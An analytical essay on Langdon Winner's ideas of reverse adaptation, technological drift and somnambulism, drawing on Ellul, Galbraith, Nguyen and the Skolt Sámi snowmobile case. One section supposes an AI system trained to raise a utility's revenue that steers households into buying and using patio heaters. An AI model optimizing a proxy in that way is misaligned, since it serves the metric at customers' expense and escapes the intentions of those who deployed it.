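# Reverse adaptation, technological drift and technological somnambulism: Langdon Winner's concepts and AI systems that run institutions

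## The picture of technology as a tool, and why Winner rejected it

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner set out three concepts in the philosophy of technology, each describing a way people can lose control of the technology they build. Reverse adaptation is "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means", so that people come to want what their large systems can supply. Technological drift is the accumulation of consequences of innovation that no person or institution foresaw or chose. Technological somnambulism, or sleepwalking, is the habit of adopting technologies that restructure life without examining or debating those changes.

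Winner had railroads, power companies, weapons builders and government agencies in mind. In his cases, people write the advertisements, lobby the legislature and draw up the plans. Companies and governments now hand some of that work to AI systems, which raises the question of whether his patterns still need people to carry them out.

### Winner and his book

Winner, born in 1944, studied political science at Berkeley during the student protests of the 1960s. He traced his interest in the subject to December 1964, when he heard a speaker on the steps of Sproul Hall urge students to put their bodies upon the gears of "the machine". He was teaching at MIT when the book came out. Three years later, in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) took up the claim that machines and structures have political qualities that people can judge alongside their efficiency. The Society for Social Studies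 of Science gave him its career award in 2020 (Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, *Langdon Winner Awarded 2020 John Desmond Bernal Prize*, 2020).

Winner's 1977 book examines the belief that technology has somehow slipped out of human control and follows a course of its own. He found this belief in the physicist Werner Heisenberg, the biologist René Dubos and a long line of novelists. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, even offered runaway technology as a partial excuse for the crimes of the Nazi regime. Winner did not accept the excuse, but he was struck that audiences found it intelligible.

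He thought the belief bizarre on its face and wanted to know why so many intelligent people held it. He planned to sort out its different versions, find the reasoning behind each and ask how much truth they contained. He treated the belief as a sign that an ordinary way of thinking about technology no longer matched people's daily experience. He conceded that the approach was one-sided, and that ideas of this kind had sometimes been associated with fascism.

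### What he took from Ellul and Galbraith

Winner drew most on the French social theorist Jacques Ellul, author of *The Technological Society*. Ellul wrote about *la technique*, his term for every method, in any field, that people have arrived at rationally and that is fully efficient. He held that as methods become very effective, people stop discussing what the methods are for. In his view, they still talk about happiness or justice, but they decide by which method performs best. Mars Hill Audio reprints Winner's discussion of this idea alongside the sociologist Robert K. Merton's remark that know-how takes on "an ultimate value".

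Winner kept Ellul's idea but criticized much of the argument around it. He objected that Ellul failed to separate science from technique and described discovery as a smooth accumulation, where historians had found conflict and false starts. Worse, Ellul's argument could not be proved wrong. If someone proposed planning or public opinion as a check on technique, Ellul would reply that each was already a product of technique.

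Winner took a more concrete account from the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, author of *The New Industrial State*. Galbraith started from the way large firms make complicated products. Production takes years and ties up a great deal of money in equipment and specialists that the firm cannot easily turn to another purpose. Such a firm cannot wait to see what customers will want, so it plans, and the planning passes from owners and chief executives to everyone who brings specialized knowledge to group decisions. Galbraith called these people the technostructure. They are not especially greedy for power. They do what the plan requires, which includes making sure that customers and governments behave predictably.

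Galbraith therefore described a "revised sequence". In the textbook order, consumers and voters say what they want, and firms and agencies respond. In the revised order, the firms shape consumer demand and public policy to suit their plans. This is the closest precursor of reverse adaptation, and Winner accepted most of it, but he did not accept Galbraith's remedy. Galbraith hoped that scientists and educators would reassert the public's goals, even though he had spent a whole book showing how far they had adapted to the technostructure. Winner also thought that the search for a ruling group missed half the problem. Besides asking who governs, he wanted to ask *what* governs, meaning which requirements of a large system would bind whoever was in charge of it.

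### What counts as technology

The meaning of "technology" had broadened a good deal by the time Winner used the word. He compared the 1909 edition of Webster's dictionary, which defined technology as the science of the industrial arts, with the 1961 edition, which defined it as the totality of means by which a people provides itself with the objects of material culture. Winner thought even the later definition was too narrow for how his contemporaries used the word.

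Winner divided technology into parts rather than imposing a new definition. *Apparatus* is the physical devices: tools, machines, weapons and appliances. *Technique* is the skills, methods, procedures and routines that people follow. *Organization* covers technical social arrangements such as factories, bureaucracies, armies and research teams. A *network* links people and apparatus across great distances. Technology in Winner's sense is all of these together. An electricity system therefore includes the turbines, the rules for bringing a power station on line and the control room staff. A tax office that uses only paper forms also counts as technology.

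Winner's definition is so broad that when he writes that a technology resists direction, much of the resistance comes from people following procedures. A sceptic may reply that he has only rediscovered how hard it is to steer a big organization. Winner defined technology this broadly because equipment, skills and organizations no longer came separately. A craftsman needs a tool and a skill, but a telephone network also needs trained staff to maintain and run it, and the staff can do little without an organization that schedules, pays and supplies them.

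### The tool-use model

The view that Winner attacked is so familiar that it hardly looks like a theory. One can call it the tool-use model, and it has four steps:

1. A person has an end in mind before any tool comes into the matter.
2. The person picks an instrument that will serve the end, usually after comparing two or more.
3. The person uses the instrument in the way that makes it work.
4. The person looks at the result and judges it by the original end.

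Someone goes through all four steps when they want a shorter board, pick up a handsaw, saw, and check the length. The common opinion that technology is neutral depends on this picture. If the goal always comes first, and comes from outside the tool, then praise and blame belong to the user.

Winner accepted this picture for a handsaw, but he objected to people who talk about telephone systems as if they were hand drills and about armies as if they were egg beaters. In a large system, almost nobody goes through all four steps. A householder who switches on a lamp enjoys the electricity network's product at the end, but has had no say in the network's purpose or design. Winner called this "utilization" to distinguish it from use. A technician at the power station is present while the system runs, but others had settled its goals long before the shift began. It is hard to name anybody who *uses*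 the grid in the full sense, from setting its purpose to judging the results.

Even a person with some authority over a complex system must follow its rules. Winner drew on Ellul, who argued that one can only use a technique correctly or leave it alone. Following the rules takes a great deal of work. Winner borrowed an example from Ralph Waldo Emerson, in which a man who builds a fine house must spend his life furnishing, guarding and repairing it. In a factory or an airline, the duties fall on thousands of employees, who arrive at a fixed hour to do precisely specified work. These employees are inside the tool, and Winner wrote that "we do not use technologies so much as live them".

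Winner went further and said that the straight line from end to means to result is the exception in modern practice. He suggested working out how much of the US federal budget, or of a year's consumer spending, fits the tool-use model and how much fits his own, but he did not do it. His examples establish that the tool-use model misdescribes some very important cases, but they cannot show how common those cases are.

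### What Winner does not claim

It would be easy to read all this as a story about machines with minds of their own, and Winner took trouble to prevent it. He blamed bad science fiction for the idea that life springs up in apparatus by itself. What looks like life in a machine, he argued, is human activity that people have put there and no longer direct. He also denied that technical means ever part company entirely with human wants and decisions. People are present at each step, desiring, thinking and deciding. He put it in terms of a car: his argument does not mean that nobody is at the wheel, or that the car drives itself. It means that the relation between car and driver is not the one that the driver supposes. (Some cars now do drive themselves, which Winner could safely treat as absurd in 1977.)

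Winner is not a technological determinist either, at least in the strong sense. He defined strong determinism as the view that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition affecting all its patterns of life, and that changes in technology are the single most important source of social change. The anthropologist Leslie White believed both claims. Winner replied that nobody can isolate one cause from others such as climate, religion and markets, and that societies shape their tools as well as being shaped by them. He kept a weaker idea from Karl Marx, that each generation inherits technology it did not choose and has to live within the limits that technology sets. Other technologies were possible and still are, but people mostly fail to discuss them, which is why he preferred the word "somnambulism" to "determinism". The stronger view persists in public talk about AI. Technology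 and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* contrasts academic specialists, who hold that societies shape their technologies, with nearly every influential American who speaks about AI, who present it as at some level out of control.

Winner warned against the "linguistic hook" that lets people attach active verbs to lifeless things, but he did not always heed his own warning. He wrote that a system "may decide" to seek a political cure for its problems, or "may not wish" to disappear. He explained that by "system" he meant a large body of people and machines, and that the behaviour belonged to the whole body, people included. That explanation was good enough in 1977, but these verbs need closer examination now that AI systems make some of the decisions.

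### Optimizing AI systems and proxies

Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, but they produce most modern AI systems by training. The makers choose a task and a way of scoring performance, and a training procedure then repeatedly adjusts a very large set of internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody writes down what the system should do in each situation, and often nobody knows in advance what it will do. An *optimizing AI system* is one that its makers train, or its operators direct, to raise some measured quantity, and that finds its own ways of doing so. One example is a program that a video site trains to increase the number of minutes people watch.

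Minutes watched are a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the viewers, and perhaps the site's owners, actually want, in this case something like enjoyment. Proxies are much older than AI. Winner described how American colleges relied on multiple-choice examinations that a computer could score from pencil marks. The score stood in for a student's education, but the examinations did not test writing. An official of the testing organization reported that teachers had warned that schools would stop valuing what the College Board did not require. In that case, students and teachers adapted to the test. An optimizing AI system itself searches for whatever raises the number, and it may well find methods that do so without improving enjoyment or education.

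### Three readings of "the system wants"

Saying that an electric utility "wants" demand to grow can mean three different things. The test for telling them apart is original to this report, not Winner's.

The word "wants" may be a *figure of speech*. Suppose a town gains residents, its utility sells more power every year, and a journalist writes that the utility wants demand to grow. Nothing in the company is pushing demand upward, so the journalist could write that demand is growing and lose no information.

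"The utility wants demand to grow" may describe *a pattern carried out by people*. If the regulator lets the utility earn a fixed percentage on the money it has invested in plant, more demand justifies more plant, and more plant brings more profit. So the sales department promotes electric heating and the planners publish forecasts of shortage. Winner's example was the power companies that spent millions advertising luxury appliances while warning the public of an energy crisis. No single employee has to aim at the whole pattern, but someone chooses each step and could refuse, and the sentence is fair shorthand for what they do together.

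Or it may describe *a literal mechanism*. The utility turns its dealings with customers over to an AI system and trains it to raise revenue per household. The managers expect better tariffs and fewer unpaid bills. The system tries out thousands of variations in messages, discounts and thermostat settings, and training strengthens the ones that bring in money. Among them is a run of offers that leaves many households with electric patio heaters and the habit of using them. For "wants" to be literal in a case like this, three conditions have to hold:

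- **The machine's objective, or the process that selects which machines stay in use, favours the pattern.** Here it does, since a household that uses more power pays more. A utility that tried out many programs and kept the best earners would get the same effect by selection, even if nobody had given any one program a revenue target.
- **The pattern stops when the payoff is removed.** One could credit the system only with revenue from the power each household would have used anyway, train it again and see whether the patio-heater offers disappear. If they continue, something else explains them, perhaps a quirk in the data.
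- **No person has to intend the pattern.** If the managers had told the system to get people hooked on patio heaters, it would be a tool in the old sense, doing what its users meant it to do.

A mechanism can meet all three without being conscious. Such a mechanism also doesn't excuse the people around it in the way Speer hoped runaway technology would excuse him. The managers are responsible for choosing revenue as the target, even though none of them planned the patio heaters or needed to know about them.

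## Winner's case: how large systems come to set the ends they serve

Winner used the term reverse adaptation for two processes. In the first, individuals apply the standards of their work to parts of life where those standards do not belong. In the second, the people who run large organizations begin to manage the outside goals that the organizations are supposed to serve, much as they manage fuel and spare parts. The argument about organizations is more original, but it depends on the argument about individuals, because nobody can create wants in people who are not open to acquiring them.

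### Efficiency outside the factory

Efficiency means getting the most output from each unit of input, which matters in a power station. Winner complained that people had begun to ask for it in leisure, learning and conversation as well. Speed is useful in some operations, but people had also come to admire it for its own sake.

Winner's example was the fashion for speed-reading courses, which promised faster reading and better comprehension. Nietzsche had advised readers to take a walk and think over what they found in a book. Speed-reading courses treat reading purely as a way of taking in information, so by their standards the walk is wasted time. Winner invited his own readers to stop and think of similar cases, and warned them that this would slow their reading considerably.

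Winner saw nothing perverse in efficiency or accuracy in themselves. People need these virtues at work, practise them all day and then apply them to everything else. He offered a psychological explanation for this and a social one. He took the psychological one from Kenneth Keniston, who had studied alienated young Americans. Keniston thought their society demanded so much problem-solving and self-control that these capacities dominated the rest of the personality, at the expense of play and feeling. He called this a "dictatorship of the ego".

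The social explanation concerns the way institutions arrange decisions. In the passage that Mars Hill Audio reprints, Winner wrote that questions of "how" come to "overpower and retailor" questions of "why". For example, a committee choosing between two filing systems can compare their prices and speeds, but a member who asks what the files are for will seem to be off topic.

All this is plausible, but Winner offered little evidence for it. He allowed that "heroic efforts" might keep the standards of work out of the rest of life, but said it was hard to see how they could fail to spread in the long run. Yet many people who work in efficient offices garden inefficiently at home, apparently without heroic effort.

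### When a need becomes a need for a machine

Winner was more convincing when he described how general ends turn into specific ones. The wish to move about becomes the wish to own a car. The need to communicate becomes a need for telephone service, and the need to eat becomes a need for a refrigerator, a stove and a convenient supermarket. Cars do get people about, but anyone who needs one also needs roads and fuel, and so has a reason to support whoever supplies them. Winner called the demand for these supporting parts the technological imperative. He remarked that he voted for Consolidated Edison, the New York power company, every time he switched on his electric typewriter.

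Measurement also changes the ends a system serves, and Winner's example was the College Board's examinations. He reported that American high-school seniors often spent most of their time preparing for them. He called such measurement self-fulfilling because schools teach what the test measures, and the test then looks like a fair measure of what they teach. His evidence that writing had suffered was a testing official's remark from a newspaper, and he gave no figures on how well students wrote.

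Ellul drew the more drastic conclusion that people who decide only by which method performs best are merely recording a result, which a machine could also do. Winner thought this one of the most unsettling arguments in Ellul's book.

### From size to control of the ends

The institutional argument starts with size. A modern network joins many parts that once worked separately and now rely on one another. If one important link fails, the whole network may stop. Winner called this *apraxia*, the medical term for the inability to coordinate one's movements. His examples were the East Coast blackout of 1965 and the energy crisis that followed the Middle East war of 1973.

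The managers of such a network cannot leave essential supplies to chance. If they run a steelworks that depends on another company's coal, they can sign a long-term contract or buy the mine. Either way, they gain control of something that used to be outside the firm. They do this by planning, which Winner defined as "intelligent anticipation plus control".

So far the network still serves a purpose that came from outside, and Winner granted that every technology starts with one. He then noted that managers depend on the public's wishes just as they depend on coal. Customers may change their habits, or a legislature may set a new goal. The original purpose can also become an obstacle, as it would for a company that set out to light a town and has now lit it. Managers therefore have a reason to plan for ends as they plan for other inputs. In his strongest wording, Winner hypothesized that beyond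 a certain level of technological development, freely chosen and strongly asserted purposes are "a luxury that can no longer be permitted".

If rationality means fitting means to ends, these managers have reversed it by fitting ends to means. They have still perfected rationality in the sense of arranging the parts of an operation to work together smoothly.

One step in this argument is weak, because managers' need for control does not by itself give them control over what people want. They could also respond to uncertainty by keeping reserves or building smaller plants. Winner partly conceded this when he wrote that if large systems really had to wait for independent needs, there would probably be fewer of them, and they would be less highly developed. His argument is therefore partly about which systems survive. The giant systems that last will tend to be those whose managers found a way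 to secure demand, whether or not anyone intended to create a world full of such systems.

### Five strategies

Winner listed five ways in which this happens, and in all his examples people do the work.

The first is to *control markets*. Winner followed Galbraith, who described three methods. A firm can buy its suppliers or outlets, so that a bargain over price becomes a transfer between departments. It can grow large enough to dictate terms to smaller firms. Or it can sign long contracts, ideally with the government, that fix prices and quantities. Winner thought it nostalgic to believe that markets control large systems, but he was too confident. General Motors, one of Galbraith's examples, went bankrupt in 2009 after decades of losing customers to foreign carmakers.

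Managers can also *control the politics* that is supposed to regulate them. Winner pointed to the railroads, the oil companies, the food and drug producers and the public utilities, which had all come to dominate the agencies that set their rules. He wrote that nobody was surprised to find Standard Oil spending millions to fight laws against pollution. He thought the best examples were public bodies, such as the Army Corps of Engineers, which could more or less write their own instructions. He claimed only that this happens often enough for people to consider it normal.

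A third strategy is to *find a new mission* when the old one runs out. After NASA had put men on the Moon, its managers proposed a space shuttle, voyages to Mars, Venus and Jupiter, colonies on asteroids and a new type of aircraft for short trips. Winner noticed that the argument each time was that the country must not break up the team. He found similar reasoning among the aircraft makers. The nation may not need another bomber, but the manufacturer needs the contract and Seattle or Los Angeles needs the manufacturer, so people conclude that the nation needs the bomber.

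This strategy often fails. NASA got its shuttle, but its share of federal spending fell from more than 4 percent in 1966 to about 1 percent in the mid-1970s. Winner also listed the American supersonic airliner as an example, but Congress had stopped funding it in 1971. The people who ran these programs tried to set the nation's goals, but Congress could still refuse to go along.

Managers can *propagate the needs they serve*, through advertising, product design and promotion, until the public wants whatever they are best able to make at that moment. Winner's examples were automatic garage door openers and extra-dry deodorant. (An AI system like the one that sold the patio heaters would do this without a sales department.)

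Finally, they can *discover or create a crisis*. Winner described two kinds, the threat and the shortage. When Congress loses interest in new weapons, the Department of Defense produces new intelligence of a "gap" in that area. This works best when the military establishments of two rival powers can each point to the other's growth, which Winner called a perfect circle. A shortage depends instead on who has the information. A gas company knows far more than anyone else about its reserves and its customers. When it announces a shortage, outsiders can see that supplies are low, but they are in no position to ask what caused it or what the alternatives are. Winner added that the shortage may be real. The company doesn't have to lie about it, only to be selective about what it publishes.

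### Selling electricity during a shortage

Large systems can combine these strategies. When power companies promoted appliances in the middle of an energy crisis, Winner called it "double reverse adaptation". The advertising raises demand, which worsens the shortage, and the shortage then becomes a reason to build more power stations.

A dispute in New York offers a check on this claim. In 1973 the state's Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, found that the utilities did not have enough fuel for the coming winter. According to the environmental-law database Ecolex, the commission ordered them to stop all advertising that promoted the use of electricity. The order also covered subsidy payments and employee incentives, which suggests that utilities had used these to raise demand. The commission kept the ban after the shortage had eased, and one of the utilities sued.

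The case reached the Supreme Court, which struck down the ban in 1980 by eight votes to one. Teaching American History's *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* reprints the main opinions. Justice Lewis Powell, for the majority, accepted that promotion raises demand, because the company would hardly contest the ban unless it expected to sell more electricity. But he found the ban too broad, because it also blocked advertisements for equipment that would save energy or use no more than the alternatives. Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but pointed out that the majority had cited no data on the link between advertising and consumption. William Rehnquist, the only dissenter, doubted that a state-created monopoly had any such right to free speech.

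The case supports Winner on one point, in that a utility thought the freedom to promote electricity was worth litigating up to the Supreme Court. It fits the rest of his account less well. The regulator declared the shortage and then told the utilities to stop promoting electricity use, which an agency controlled by the utilities would not have done. Blackmun's complaint also applies to Winner, who showed that companies spent a great deal on advertising but not how much demand it produced.

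### Real needs that are not independent

An obvious objection is that people's needs have always depended on what is available and on what their neighbours have. Nobody in 1800 needed a telephone. Winner called this undoubtedly correct but replied that needs were now stimulated much more, through deliberate planning, than in any earlier period.

He also refused to call the resulting needs false. A man who says he absolutely must have an automatic garage door opener really does want one. Winner claimed instead that such needs are not *autonomous*, because people have them largely through the efforts of an organization that depended on people having them.

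The economist Friedrich Hayek had made a similar objection to Galbraith in 1961, in an essay collected in *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025). Galbraith had argued that if producers create a want while satisfying it, the want cannot be very urgent. The blog Austrian Economics and Liberty (2012) reproduces Hayek's reply, in which he called the first part of the argument "perfectly true" and the conclusion a complete non sequitur. He argued that almost everything people want beyond food, shelter and sex comes to them from other people, so Galbraith's reasoning would make music and literature unimportant too.

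Hayek's reply does not refute Winner, who was concerned with control and never said that created wants are unimportant. In the tool-use model, the public's wants are an outside standard for judging what producers do. If producers helped create those wants, a satisfied customer is weaker evidence that the product was worth making, even if the customer's want is urgent and sincere.

The remaining question is how much large organizations shape what people want. A friend who recommends a novel also creates a want, and an advertising campaign that adds two percent to sales leaves most of the demand as it was. Winner needed to show that large organizations now shape wants so thoroughly that the public's wishes no longer restrain those organizations. He asserted that their influence over wants had grown, and he may well have been right, but he did not measure it.

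### What Winner left open

Winner acknowledged some of these gaps. He did not claim that the five patterns are universal. Sometimes people choose an end and then find the means, and sometimes this process mixes with reverse adaptation. He predicted that reverse adaptation would become more important as large systems came to dominate more of life, and he left others to test that prediction.

He also wrote that he was not arguing that anything was "inherently wrong" with the pattern, only that it violates the usual picture of how people use technology and so leaves them with false expectations. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter, in which he described consumers in a state "bordering on mass hysteria". Perhaps he wanted a description that readers with different politics could accept, but he did not keep his own judgment out of it.

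### Technocracy without technocrats

Winner's most important disagreement with Ellul was about where this leads. Ellul thought technology would go on centralizing until a powerful state controlled everything. His example was electricity networks. They may start out separate, but engineers soon connect them because separation is expensive and causes technical difficulties. The connected networks then have to fit in with the railroads, the factories and so on, and only the state can coordinate them all.

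Winner accepted much of this reasoning but thought integration would stall before it was complete. At that point, a country would have several enormous systems, each run by people who had learned to manage their own markets and regulators. These people would have the motive and the power to resist a central planner. They would go to the government for money and favourable rules without necessarily giving up control of their affairs. In Winner's version, influence runs mostly from the large systems to the state.

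This changed what Winner meant by technocracy. The word usually means rule by technical experts, and researchers had looked for such a group with mixed results. Winner asked what governs rather than who governs (quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*), so he thought they were looking for the wrong thing.

Winner therefore redefined technocracy as a condition in which a whole society faces technological imperatives and reverse-adapted goals as overwhelming necessities. It shows in the decisions that any intelligent officeholder would have to make, given accurate information about the state of the technical systems. The officeholder needs no technical training. A senator who votes for a bomber because thousands of voters build it is taking part in technocracy in this sense, even if he doesn't know how it flies. Winner observed that politicians regard such behaviour as realism.

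A Marxist would object that these necessities are a pretext, because the owners of industry arrange matters to suit themselves and then claim that nothing else is possible. Winner answered that whoever is in charge will have to take roughly the same steps, and he cited as evidence a country that had got rid of its capitalists.

In *State and Revolution*, written just before the Bolsheviks took power in 1917, Lenin promised that ordinary workers would take turns at administration and that bureaucracy would disappear. He also wanted strict industrial discipline, and soon afterwards he recommended Frederick Taylor's scientific management, an American system of timing and standardizing each motion of a worker's job. He thought the engineers would obey the armed workers just as they had obeyed the capitalists. Winner judged that half a century later the Soviet Union had done remarkably well at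 production and military strength but failed miserably at abolishing classes and giving workers control. He concluded that the technology had displaced the revolution's ends.

The example is ingenious, but one country cannot prove his claim. Winner admitted that war, economic crisis, factional struggles and the leaders' personalities also played a part. A ruling party that tolerated no rivals had its own reasons to deny workers control, whatever machinery it had inherited. His praise for Soviet production is also harder to accept now. Still, if Winner is right, replacing the people at the top will change little unless somebody also changes the technology.

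### Value capture

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) has since given a more exact account of something close to the personal form of reverse adaptation, though he does not cite Winner. He begins with a relative who went on holiday to Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily step totals. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

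He defines value capture by three conditions:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still taking shape.
2. Their surroundings, often an institution, offer an explicit version of some value, typically simplified, standardized or expressed as a number.
3. They adopt that version unaltered, and it comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

The third condition excludes many uses of proxies. Someone who counts steps for a few months, then asks whether she feels healthier and drops the wristband if she doesn't, still controls the proxy. Nguyen also describes a half-hidden form, in which a scholar still says she cares about truth but judges every article by its citation count.

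His main evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the law school rankings in *US News and World Report*. Before the rankings, some schools trained corporate lawyers and others served poor communities, and applicants had to think about which they wanted. Afterwards, a school with an unusual mission dropped in the rankings and then lost donations and applicants, so most schools gave up their missions.

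Nguyen points out that this need not be value capture, because the administrators may have kept their old values and responded to pressure. The applicants are a better example, since most of them seemed to care about the rank itself. Winner's College Board story doesn't make this distinction. Teachers who stopped assigning essays may have come to value writing less, or they may have valued it as much as ever and given in, and only the first would be an adjustment of *ends*.

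According to Nguyen, metrics are narrow because large institutions must collect information in many places and add it up, so they need measures that mean the same thing everywhere. He takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides, a hide being enough to support an average family. People could tell from the number of hides how many families the land would support, but the size of a hide varied with the soil, and only locals could judge it. An acre is the same everywhere, so distant officials can use it, but they can't tell from it how many people the land will feed. Even a well-meaning charity, where no one wanted power over anybody, would need standard measures.

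People adopt these measures partly because it is a relief to have a number that lets them see how well they are doing and explain themselves easily to others. Nguyen does not think the trade is always bad, and he accepts that campaigns for vaccination or against climate change need clear common targets. He objects when large-scale measures crowd out values that people could have fitted to their own lives. His remedy is "value federalism", in which people pursue some values on a large scale and keep others local or personal. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he applied the idea to technologies as well as institutions.

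Nguyen worries that his captured runner has goals that suit her badly. Winner's consumer may be perfectly content with his garage door, but Winner worries that the manufacturer can no longer learn anything independent from that contentment. Winner's argument also doesn't need a metric, since nobody scores the wish to own a car.

Nguyen also gives a reason to doubt that more public participation would fully solve the problem. The humanities departments at his university met to agree on what they wanted from the administration. They settled on 5 percent more faculty posts and a 20 percent increase in the representation of people of color. Nguyen also wanted to ask for creativity, but nobody could track it from year to year. Even though the professors set the goals themselves, the goals were narrower than their values.

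Reverse adaptation and value capture differ most in who gains. Winner's managers shape people's wants because their organizations profit from it, but value capture can happen when nobody profits. The United Nations' Human Development Index ranks countries by quality of life. The committee behind it warned loudly that the ranking was a gross oversimplification, and no money or other reward depended on it, yet governments around the world became intensely concerned with their positions. Literal reverse adaptation would stop if someone removed the payoff, but governments cared about this ranking without one. So the fact that people take up a goal that suits some institution or machine is not by itself evidence that anything steered them towards it.

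## Winner's case: change that accumulates without anyone choosing it

In most cases of reverse adaptation somebody gains. The power company sells more electricity, or the aircraft maker keeps its contract. Technological drift needs no such beneficiary. In Winner's account, it arises because a great many technologies, each developed with only a few considerations in mind, affect one another. Each user may stay in full control of his own machine while the whole society ends up somewhere nobody was heading. (Nothing in this description requires the users to be human, so it could also apply to AI systems that each pursue a target of their own.)

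Winner preferred "drift" to "determinism" because the process follows no law and has no inevitable end. In his supertanker example, Aristotle Onassis decided to build a fleet, and his designers decided on the hulls. When a badly built tanker breaks up and covers a beach with oil, decades of technical and social change have led to the wreck. Winner's reply to the idea that society "chose" all this was that "we do not remember having been consulted".

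### The snowmobile in Sevettijärvi

His best case comes from *The Snowmobile Revolution* (1973), the anthropologist Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, a reindeer-herding people in the far north of Finland. Finland had already lost their home territory to the Soviet Union in the Second World War, and most people from the old village of Suenjel had moved to the area around Sevettijärvi (Itkonen, 2018, *Changing Work Patterns of the Skolt Sámi*).

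A schoolteacher bought the first snowmobile in the region in late 1961, mainly for fishing trips. According to Helander-Renvall's *Logical Adaptation to Modern Technology*, the neighbouring herding district of Kaldoaivi bought two machines in 1962 to try out. The northern districts had 60 by the winter of 1963–64 and 335 a couple of years later.

The herders wanted a faster way to round up reindeer, and snowmobiles let them do the annual roundup in a single operation. They no longer had to stay close to the animals all winter. Once they stopped doing so, tame reindeer went wild, and only an organized party of snowmobiles could bring them in. The herds became less fertile and shrank, possibly because the chase strained pregnant females.

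The machines also cost money to buy and run. Many families ran short of cash, sold their animals and eventually gave up herding. Some men took wage work, which hurt their pride. Others became unemployed, which had never happened to anyone in the traditional culture. Families who did well with the machines could afford washing machines, telephones and chain saws. By Winner's account, a highly egalitarian society became a hierarchical one "almost overnight".

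The Skolts deliberately chose a faster vehicle, but not the wild reindeer, smaller herds and class of families without reindeer that resulted. Each family also made decisions along the way, such as when to sell its stock, but Winner called these adaptive responses to a new situation rather than choices in the proper sense. Helander-Renvall describes the pressure in Kaldoaivi, where herding on skis became harder and harder. A family that gave in and bought a snowmobile was choosing, but its neighbours had already removed the option of herding on skis, which it might have preferred.

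In Kaldoaivi, the wealthy and influential herders bought machines first, and Helander-Renvall writes that they had the means to force others to follow. Müller-Wille, who studied the surrounding municipality of Utsjoki, likewise attributes the speed of adoption to leaders with strong influence in the reindeer association. If a few big owners push everybody else into mechanizing, that is partly an exercise of power, even if the owners did not foresee all the results either.

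The snowmobile also did not have the same effect everywhere. Stammler (2009), in *Mobile Phone Revolution in the Tundra?*, argues that it brought no comparable revolution to the Russian tundra. Distances were longer, fuel and spare parts were hard to get, and Soviet planners preferred aircraft and helicopters. Herders could also already control a herd well from a sledge. Nakada (2021), in *Reindeer Sleds and Snowmobiles*, makes a similar point about herders in Sakha, in eastern Siberia. Stammler thinks that even in western Europe, mechanized transport was not the only cause of the changes.

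The later history of Sevettijärvi supports him. Itkonen reports that all the Skolts there lived at least partly from reindeer in 1951, but only a quarter did in 2002. He blames mechanization but also the Finnish state. After Finland joined the European Union in 1995, the state subsidized larger herds and gave nothing to owners of fewer than 80 animals.

All this is evidence against the claim that snowmobiles by themselves produce inequality. It is weaker evidence against the idea of drift, which concerns technologies in combination with everything around them. But officials wrote the subsidy rule, and attributing the whole decline to drift would understate their responsibility.

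### Surprises, and things nobody tried to prevent

By the 1970s "unintended consequences" had become a stock phrase, and Winner thought it covered several different things. Some consequences are purely physical, as when a factory dumps mercury into a brook and harms the wildlife downstream, or when many small discharges add up in a way that is much harder to trace. Others come about through people's decisions. It makes some sense to say that the car changed the American family, but it did so through what people did with cars. A new device can have many uses that its inventor may not know of. Philo Farnsworth, who developed an early television tube, had a very limited sense of television's social consequences. In the Skolt case, the strain on pregnant reindeer was a physical effect, while winter herding disappeared because of people's decisions.

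The distinction affects which results can be predicted. A chemist can test what mercury does to fish, but testing a snowmobile would not have shown that herders would stop spending the winter with their animals.

Winner also distinguished problems that nobody could have foreseen from those that people could have foreseen but did nothing about. He put much of the trouble of his day, including pollution, congestion and noise, in the second group. He wrote that the world is not so complicated that nobody could have anticipated the rising noise level in cities and limited it before it damaged people's health.

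More recently, Andrews points out in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* that an unintended effect may be fully expected. A doctor who prescribes a painkiller that causes drowsiness does not want the patient to be drowsy, but knows it will happen and advises against driving. Winner was more interested in effects that people did not expect only because they had not looked for them.

### "Unintention"

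He then asked why they had not looked. Unintended consequences, he wrote, are "not not intended". In its modest form, this means that the original plan seldom contained anything to prevent them. He claimed that such precautions had been virtually unheard of until recently, which is an exaggeration. Since 1938, American law had required drug makers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

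The bolder form of the claim is that Western societies rely on technology to do more than anyone planned. Winner asked readers to imagine a world in which every technology did exactly what its makers intended and nothing else. That world would be very limited, and hardly anyone would want to live in it. People expect unplanned benefits from an invention and accept unplanned harms in return. So every plan contains what he called an "unintention", a tacit reliance on results that nobody has specified. Asking in advance what the computer would mean for civilized life, and planning for it, would have gone against the way things are normally done. People call the accumulated result progress, but Winner called it "a voluntary determinism" because it works only as long as nobody insists on knowing the outcome too early.

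Winner cited the way people talked as evidence. Even a National Academy of Sciences report on the side effects of technology included repeated assurances that its purpose was not to curb or restrain technology. The novelist Ayn Rand went further and called a restricted technology a contradiction in terms.

The argument explains how drift can be both chosen and unchosen. A society may choose not to ask what a technology will do, a habit Winner also described as sleepwalking, without choosing any of the particular effects. But relying on surprises in general differs from intending each one. Recklessness might be a closer word, since people know they are running some risk and do not find out which. That charge is fair against a chemical company that has never tested what it pours into the river, but much harder to bring against a herder buying his first snowmobile.

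### Losers who find out too late

Drift also causes trouble for pluralism, a standard account of democracy that goes back to James Madison. According to this theory, people know their own interests, form groups to defend them and compete with other groups. Political scientists such as Robert Dahl and David Truman had developed it into the leading description of American politics.

Winner objected that people often cannot organize against a harm because they do not know it is coming. By the time they notice it, the change may be irreversible, and they can only ask for compensation or a larger share of the benefits. He called this late response "barndoor closure" and suggested that it belonged with the pork barrel and log-rolling among the customs of American politics. In Sevettijärvi, the families ruined by snowmobiles could not have organized against the first one, because no family had been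 ruined yet.

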